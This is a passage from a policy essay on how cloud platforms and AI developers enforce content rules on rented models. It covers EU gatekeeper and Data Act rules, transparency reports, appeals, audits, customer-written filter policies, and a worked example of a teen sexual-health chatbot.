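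In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, went further and proposed a clause allowing agencies to use AI for any lawful government purpose. The Pentagon had already demanded similar wording from Anthropic. Such a clause would override a developer's usage policy only for the federal government. It would not change the rules for the police analyst at a city force or for the novelist.

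These rules apply only to what the government buys, but developers may find it cheaper to train one model for everyone. If so, the government's idea of neutrality would also shape the models that private customers use on every cloud. That may not happen, because the order lets a seller comply partly by disclosing its instructions to the model or its test results, and developers can also make separate government versions. Nobody has shown how much the order has changed the models that private companies rent, and it doesn't entitle those companies to demand anything.

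### Are AWS and Azure gatekeepers?

European competition policy treats cloud platforms as businesses that are hard to leave. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which forced Apple to accept rival app stores, could soon apply to cloud services. On 25 June, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) announced the provisional view that AWS and Azure should be designated as gatekeepers under the act.

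The Commission's reasons are the platforms' size and customer lock-in. AWS and Azure are the EU's two largest clouds, and the Commission believes that their customers face high switching costs. It also found that AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that AWS and Azure seemed to keep much of the new demand for AI within their own ecosystems. For example, a company might choose AWS to use Claude and then put its database there too.

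Neither service meets the DMA's usual numerical tests. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* (Manganelli, 2026) explains that a gatekeeper normally has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. For a cloud, only people who deal with it directly and pay it in some way count as end users. The crime-fiction company counts, but its novelists don't, since they have no relationship with AWS. Oddly, a cloud that drove independent software companies off its platform would be less likely to qualify as a gatekeeper, because it would have fewer business users.

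The Commission can designate a company that doesn't meet the numerical thresholds if its service is an important gateway between businesses and their users. Manganelli thinks this requirement is the weak point in the case for designating cloud platforms, because a cloud mostly supplies an input and doesn't bring two groups together as an app store does. Manganelli argues that lock-in can strengthen an existing gateway but can't turn a supplier into one.

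One of Manganelli's solutions is to look at the clouds' marketplaces, including Bedrock, Foundry and Google's equivalent. There, the cloud does stand between model developers and the companies that use their models, and often sells competing models of its own. The marketplaces fit the DMA better, but the business users that most obviously need protection would then be developers such as Anthropic. The crime-fiction company would benefit mainly from a wider choice of models.

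The European Commission had not designated AWS and Azure as gatekeepers by early December. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission had a draft decision and that its timing could slip. On 30 November, *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure als Gatekeeper zusätzliche Pflichten auferlegen* (Dobler, 2026) still described the new duties as ones the Commission wanted to impose. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that two unnamed sources expected the designation but that the Commission had not confirmed it.

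Once designated, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply, so even a decision in December would change little before June 2027. After that, they could be fined up to 10 per cent of their worldwide sales for a violation, or up to 20 per cent for repeated violations.

Google is not part of the designation cases. In *Levelling the playing field for cloud services*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, warned that leaving Google out could give it an unfair advantage.

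### What a gatekeeper would owe its customers

These are the duties most likely to matter to a company that builds on a cloud:

| Duty under the DMA | What it could mean for the crime-fiction company | Does it concern content rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't restrict switching between services reached through the platform (Article 6(6)) | AWS could not put technical obstacles in the way of using a rival's software | No |
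| Provide data free of charge and let users move it (Articles 6(9) and 6(10)) | It could take the data from its use of AWS elsewhere | No |
| Don't use business users' private data to compete with them (Article 6(2)) | Amazon could not study its traffic to build a rival writing tool | No |
| Don't require the gatekeeper's own login or payment service (Article 5(7)) | It could use another company's login system | No |
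| Don't stop users from complaining to public authorities (Article 5(6)) | It could report a suspected violation whatever its contract said | Only indirectly |
| Don't set disproportionate conditions for ending the service (Article 6(13)) | It could cancel without undue difficulty | Probably not |

Manganelli bases a principle of "cloud neutrality" on the first of these duties. The duty concerns customers' freedom to choose and combine services, not whether a cloud is neutral about what they publish.

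The last duty in the table gives a suspended customer only a weak argument. The customer could argue that AWS's power to cut it off within days is disproportionate, but the DMA's recitals discuss gatekeepers that make it hard for people to unsubscribe, not ones that cut customers off too easily.

Article 6(12) contains a more useful duty, but it covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. It requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access and a way to settle disputes outside court. If it applied to Bedrock, the crime-fiction company might argue that a vague ban, enforced without an appeal, was unfair. Even then, it is uncertain how far "fair" conditions extend beyond prices and commercial terms to rules about violence or sex.

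The Commission could in principle apply Article 6(12) to clouds, because the DMA allows it to extend a duty from some kinds of platform to others. In November 2025 it opened a third investigation, into whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services, and it planned to report by around May 2027. But its press release describes an inquiry into competition and unfair practices and doesn't mention content.

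### The right to leave

According to Stan, AWS objects to the designation on the grounds that the EU already regulates cloud services through the Data Act. That law has applied since September 2025 and covers cloud services generally, including Google's. A provider can require at most two months' notice before a customer starts switching, and then normally has 30 days to complete the move. If that is technically impossible, it can take up to seven months. From 12 January 2027, it may not charge for the switch, including for moving the data out.

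This is worth more to a bank than to the crime-fiction company, because the company's main expense in moving is labour, which the Data Act doesn't pay for. The company can take its own data, such as its stored prompts and answers, but not the provider's or a developer's intellectual property. It might not be able to take a customised version of Claude, even if it supplied all the examples used to customise it.

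The timetable is also designed for customers who choose to leave. A company that AWS suspends on Friday needs a working chatbot by Monday, so a right to switch providers over several weeks comes too late for its users.

Article 13 of the Data Act might help, because it protects businesses from unfair terms that another business imposes without negotiation. It presumes that a term is unfair if it lets the company that imposed it end the contract at unreasonably short notice. Whether the notice is unreasonably short depends partly on whether the customer can find a comparable service. But Article 13 covers only terms about data, and the presumption doesn't apply if the company has serious grounds for ending the contract that quickly. AWS would argue that a breach of its content rules was a serious ground, so the dispute would again depend on what "glorify" means.

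Britain has chosen a lighter approach. In 2025 the CMA found that hardly any customers switched clouds, and it could have investigated whether AWS and Microsoft needed special rules. Instead, in March 2026 it accepted voluntary commitments from both companies on data-transfer fees and on making their clouds work together, and turned its formal powers to Microsoft's business software. This may bring customers some benefit sooner than a long investigation would. But the commitments don't cover blocked content or suspensions, and British customers can't rely on them as they could on a legal duty.

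Easier switching puts some pressure on cloud platforms' content rules, because a platform that blocks too much is more likely to lose customers. It puts much less pressure on a model developer's rules, such as Anthropic's ban on sex scenes, because those still apply when a customer uses the same model on another cloud.

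## Proposals for holding platforms to account

A company can leave a strict supplier only if it knows which one it is. Cobbe and colleagues call the point in a supply chain beyond which a company can't see its "accountability horizon". The crime-fiction company knows that it rents Claude from AWS, but it doesn't know how either supplier's reviewers work, and Anthropic may not know that the novelist exists.

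Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain its conduct to another that can impose consequences. By that standard, publishing a usage policy doesn't make a platform accountable, because customers can't use it to make the platform justify a suspension. They propose no specific reforms, but they want duties to fall on whoever actually controls the matter, regardless of what the provider's non-negotiable contract says. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly suggests dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. If a stabbing scene were blocked, Anthropic would answer for Claude's refusals and for the word "glorify", AWS for how its staff interpret that word, and the crime-fiction company for what it tells the novelist.

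### Publishing enforcement figures

The simplest proposal is to make platforms publish how many customers they suspend, under which rules, and how often they reverse a decision. Outsiders mostly don't know this now.

Some platforms already publish a few figures. Anthropic (2025) reported that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals. In the second half of the year, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. About 3 per cent of appeals succeeded, which is similar to Apple's rate for removed apps and just as hard to interpret. Most of the banned accounts probably belonged to individuals, given how many there were, so readers can learn little from the totals about companies that build on Claude. The totals presumably also exclude customers whom AWS suspended for breaking Anthropic's rules.

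European law already requires yearly reports from hosts and other intermediaries. AWS's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers 2025. Snowflake, which sells cloud databases, has separate sheets in its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) for illegal content, breaches of its own terms, appeals and automated tools. But a blocked answer on Bedrock may not count as content moderation by a host, so these reports could omit most of what a filter does. A better report would give the number of blocks in each category and the share of customers who keep each default setting.

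Platforms can make their suspension figures look good. A platform could lower its count by quietly pressing customers to leave, or present a high count as proof of vigilance. Publishing the number of successful appeals helps a little, but an independent reviewer also has to check a sample of the decisions.

### Reasons, appeals and better complaints

In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) studied Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, three sites where people share AI models. One case shows what an open procedure can look like. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful message board, let it post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no policy that covered it. Hugging Face's chief executive first suggested keeping the model online but adding more warnings and removing the feature that let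 visitors try it in a browser. After a debate on the model's public page, where Kilcher could defend it, Hugging Face blocked access altogether.

Kilcher lost his dispute with Hugging Face, but he knew who had made the decision and why. But when Hugging Face received requests to remove models that imitated Xi Jinping singing, it took down the models and their discussion pages, apparently without a public explanation. Gorwa and Veale doubt that a growing site could debate every controversial decision openly, and AWS could hardly discuss a customer's private prompts on a public forum.

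Gorwa and Veale recommend funding a wider system of appeals, oversight and counter-notice, which lets the target of a complaint answer it. They also want platforms to give complainants an "evidence pack", a template listing the information a complaint about a model needs. On Bedrock, complainants might have to supply the prompts, the model's answers, how often the problem occurs and which rule it breaks. A campaigner who had only searched for "murder" could supply little of this. The requirement could also burden people with serious complaints, such as a woman who finds fake nudes of herself and can't tell which model made them. Gorwa and Veale allow for different packs for different complaints, so hers might need only the pictures.

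Many models on Hugging Face come with custom licences that contain vague conditions, and Gorwa and Veale are sceptical that a marketplace should enforce them all on its own initiative. They think it should at most recognise an approved list of licences whose terms are enforceable in principle. By analogy, AWS could decline to suspend anyone for glorifying violence until Anthropic supplied examples of what counts as glorifying it. Anthropic could then refuse to let AWS sell Claude, so the proposal would probably need either a law or a platform willing to risk losing those sales.

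Platforms can fairly object to giving reasons, because a detailed explanation teaches abusers what to avoid next time. They could avoid much of this risk by naming the rule and the offending passage but not the signals that led to detection, and by delaying notice when the police are investigating. Cost is a weaker objection, given that Anthropic already takes tens of thousands of appeals. For a blocked sentence, a platform could send just a category code, which the crime-fiction company could show to the novelist, and save the full explanation for suspensions.

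### Audits by outsiders

Researchers can already send test prompts to a filter, but they can't see live traffic. An audit would give an independent team a random sample of what the filter blocked in real use, and the team would judge how many of those blocks were correct.

The sample needn't be large to measure over-blocking. The filter in the earlier calculation blocked 10,940 of every million requests, and 9 per cent of those blocks were correct. An auditor who read 1,000 of the blocks would usually estimate the correct share to within about two percentage points. Measuring how many harmful requests the filter missed would take much more reading. It let through 989,060 requests, of which 50 were harmful, so the auditor would have to read nearly 20,000 on average to find one. The auditor could avoid this by planting harmful test prompts.

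On 10 November 2026 ROOST, a group that distributes open-source safety tools, announced a narrower project, independent research into the accuracy of tools that detect child sexual abuse material. It plans to publish a guide to evaluating such tools. This material is illegal almost everywhere, so the researchers will have less to disagree about than auditors who have to decide whether a murder scene is acceptable.

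Customers may not want another outside party reading their prompts. The auditor could work inside the platform's own systems, read only the traffic of customers who agree, and publish only totals. But customers who agree may differ from those who refuse. A hospital would probably refuse, and the audit would then miss its medical notes, a kind of text that filters tend to get wrong.

### Letting customers write the policy

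Most filters apply their maker's definition of harm. The maker collects thousands of texts labelled safe or unsafe and trains a classifier to reproduce the labels, without giving it the written rules. To change the definition, the maker has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier.

A newer kind of classifier reads the rules each time it makes a decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that work this way:

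1. The customer writes a policy in ordinary language.
2. The customer's software sends the model that policy and the text to check.
3. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict.
4. The customer decides whether to block the text, have a person review it or ignore the verdict.

The crime-fiction company could allow graphic killings in a story but forbid instructions for killing that would work on a real person. If the classifier kept blocking autopsy scenes, the company could add a sentence about them to its rules the same day.

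Bedrock customers get only part of this from the banned topics they can write, because those topics add to AWS's definitions of harm but can't replace them.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results from a test in which a model had to apply several policies to each text, and its answer counted as correct only if it got every policy right.

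| Model | Texts with every policy applied correctly |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal classifier, Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |
| The larger open model before this training | 32.5% |

These scores understate how accurately the models apply each individual policy. If each text came with five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right about 86 per cent of the time on each policy would get all five right only 46 per cent of the time. The figure of five is only an illustration, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. The results are also a year old, and newer models may well do better.

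Images may be harder to filter. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests filters on pictures whose correct label changes when the policy changes. One specialised filter averaged 52.5 out of 100 across four tests, two of which used such pictures.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than one that reads a policy. Reading the policy every time also takes computing power. With a 2,000-token policy and a 500-token scene, the model processes 2,500 tokens before it starts reasoning. If a small, fast classifier first picked out the 5 per cent of scenes that needed checking against the policy, the average would fall to 125 tokens per scene, not counting those the small classifier processes. OpenAI uses a similar two-stage method internally, but safety reasoning has taken up to 16 per cent of the computing for some of its launches.

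OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy. A platform that used this reasoning to give users reasons could therefore give a novelist a fluent explanation based on a nonexistent rule.

OpenAI developed these models with ROOST and tested them with companies such as Discord. It has an interest in the idea, since a customer who writes the policy also takes much of the blame when it fails. Cloud platforms might object that some customers will write careless policies, and that news coverage will name the platform anyway. A short list of fixed prohibitions would address some of these concerns. It would certainly include sexual material involving children, and probably serious help with weapons. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* makes its usage policies binding on all developers, so a custom filter doesn't exempt anyone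 from them. A custom filter also doesn't change the model's trained refusals.

### A duty to serve

The proposals above would still let a platform drop a customer after explaining why. A stronger rule would treat the platform as a common carrier, like a telephone company, which has to serve everyone on the same terms. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2021 that this approach might suit some digital platforms, and Texas applied it to large social networks in one of the laws challenged in *Moody v. NetChoice*. A cloud version might let AWS refuse a customer only for illegal activity, non-payment, security threats or a few other published reasons.

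Digital-rights groups share the worry but don't propose a legal duty to serve everyone. In Protect the Stack's *Why Infrastructure Providers Should Not Police Content*, EFF and more than 50 other organisations argue that infrastructure companies should, with rare exceptions, avoid policing content, and that governments shouldn't require them to police it.

One argument against having infrastructure companies police content is that a company such as AWS can cut off only a whole site or account, even when it objects to a single page. These companies also have little contact with the people affected, and once they cut off one site, they get more requests to cut off others. After Cloudflare withdrew protection from a neo-Nazi site, it reported a sharp rise in demands from authoritarian governments to stop protecting human rights groups. A company that operates in many countries may also end up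 applying the strictest country's rules everywhere.

These arguments apply better to hosting than to rented models. With rented models, a content filter can block a single sentence, and Bedrock has a direct relationship with the crime-fiction company, though not with the novelist. But the argument about attracting more requests applies to both, because once AWS has staff who read prompts for Anthropic, a government can ask them to look for something else.

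EFF (2022) also narrowed its idea of infrastructure. It had criticised Cloudflare for dropping Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, but the forum soon came back online using a free bot-blocking tool, with somewhat slower pages. EFF decided that a service so easy to replace wasn't really infrastructure, and that it could applaud Cloudflare's decision while still wanting essential services to stay neutral. It considers payment processors and app stores much closer to essential. By this test, a rented model is probably not infrastructure for a company that can switch to another in a few weeks. An AWS account that holds the company's website, customer list and backups is closer to being infrastructure.

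Those who want suppliers to do more can point to Civitai. According to Gorwa and Veale, after an artist complained about imitations of his style, the site emailed him to announce a contest for the best imitation. It later added private storage that kept models available to users even after the site had deleted them. When a site behaves like this, its suppliers may be the only companies that can stop it. Heim and colleagues make a more limited case for using compute providers in this way. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, argues in *When Tech Giants Cry Wolf* that American courts should be able to order the blocking of piracy sites, and dismisses warnings of technical damage as "demonstrably false". The group has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its proposal has the advantage that a judge would decide what is illegal.

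A full duty to serve would force AWS to rent models to the makers of lawful but cruel products, such as a chatbot that writes insults to send to an ex-wife. A company can reasonably refuse to have its machines write such insults. Lawmakers could address this objection by applying the duty only to storage and basic computing power, where the platform does not produce the text. They could also require platforms to keep a suspended customer's website running until an appeal ends, unless someone is in danger. Neither rule would override Anthropic's ban on sex scenes.

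### Common definitions, public machines and portable settings

Companies could also agree on definitions for terms such as "medium-severity violence". A standards body could write the definitions, publish examples and number each version, so that a customer could compare Azure with Google. MLCommons has done some of this with its list of hazards. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an experiment using MLCommons' detailed policies with gpt-oss-safeguard, so a public definition can already work with a classifier that no cloud platform controls.

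Public consultation has also been tried on a small scale, when GitHub let its users review a draft of its policy on malicious software before adopting it. Its users are mostly programmers, who understand malicious software well. A consultation on sex or blasphemy would attract many more people with much less in common, and the best-organised campaign might decide the policy.

A public standard could also become the single norm that critics fear. If a committee classed all accounts of genocide as medium-severity violence, every supplier that adopted the standard might block a history museum's material, leaving the museum with no alternative. The committee can reduce that danger by defining categories without saying which ones to block. Two platforms could then give a text the same rating but differ on whether to allow it. But regulators and big customers may still require platforms to block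 everything rated medium or above, because that rule is simple and easy to write into a contract.

Governments could offer an alternative to commercial cloud platforms by running open-weight models on public machines. The EU's AI factories already give startups and researchers time on public supercomputers, but a startup that trains a model there still needs somewhere to run its product. In the United States, a public host, unlike AWS, would be bound by the First Amendment. But it would depend for its budget on politicians, who may have strong views about what it should host.

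Portable filter settings would make it easier to move between private clouds. Customers can't simply copy their settings now because the platforms use different scales. A written policy is easier to move, but classifiers take policies in different formats. The prompts in *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests classifiers that apply written policies, show that DynaGuard takes a numbered list of rules and answers "PASS" or "FAIL", while gpt-oss-safeguard takes its policy and instructions for the answer in a separate message. Software could easily convert the format, but the customer would still have to check that the new classifier applied the rules in the same way.

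### A sexual-health service for teenagers

Suppose a charity runs a chatbot on Azure for 13- to 17-year-olds. A 15-year-old asks how to use a condom, and the filter blocks the answer as sexual content. The charity has already chosen the filter's loosest setting, and Microsoft has rejected its request to switch the filter off because the charity is an unmanaged customer.

| Proposal | What it would change | What could still go wrong |
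|---|---|---|
| Enforcement figures | The charity could see how often each supplier blocks sexual content before choosing one | The totals might not separate health advice from pornography |
| Reasons and appeal | It would learn which rule applied, and a person would read the answer | The teenager would have left long before the appeal ended |
| Independent audit | Auditors could measure how often the filter blocks health advice | Microsoft might do nothing about the result |
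| Its own policy | It could allow factual advice and ban erotic content | The classifier might misread the policy, or the model might refuse |
| Duty to serve | Microsoft could not close its account because of a campaign against sex education | The filter could go on blocking answers |
| Common definitions | It could point to a public definition that separates education from pornography | A cautious definition could block the service on every cloud |
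| Public machines | It could run an open-weight model without Azure's filter | A government opposed to sex education could end its access |
| Portable settings | It could take its policy to another cloud | It would have to test everything again |

Writing its own policy would probably help the charity most, since the problem is a definition that doesn't fit its work. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, including one on graphic sexual content that the charity could adapt. It could add that step-by-step advice on contraception is acceptable, then test the policy on a few hundred real questions from teenagers.

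The charity would still face the fixed prohibitions. OpenAI forbids exposing minors to age-inappropriate sexual content. The rule is sensible, but "age-inappropriate" is as open to interpretation as "glorify". The charity's nurses are better qualified than a Microsoft reviewer to decide what a 13-year-old should know about condoms. Microsoft can't just take a customer's word for it, though, because someone who wanted to groom children could describe his chatbot in the same way. It could check that the charity exists, ask who supervises the advice and read some test conversations. This might take someone a day or two, and Microsoft would have to be willing to do it for a customer that pays very little.
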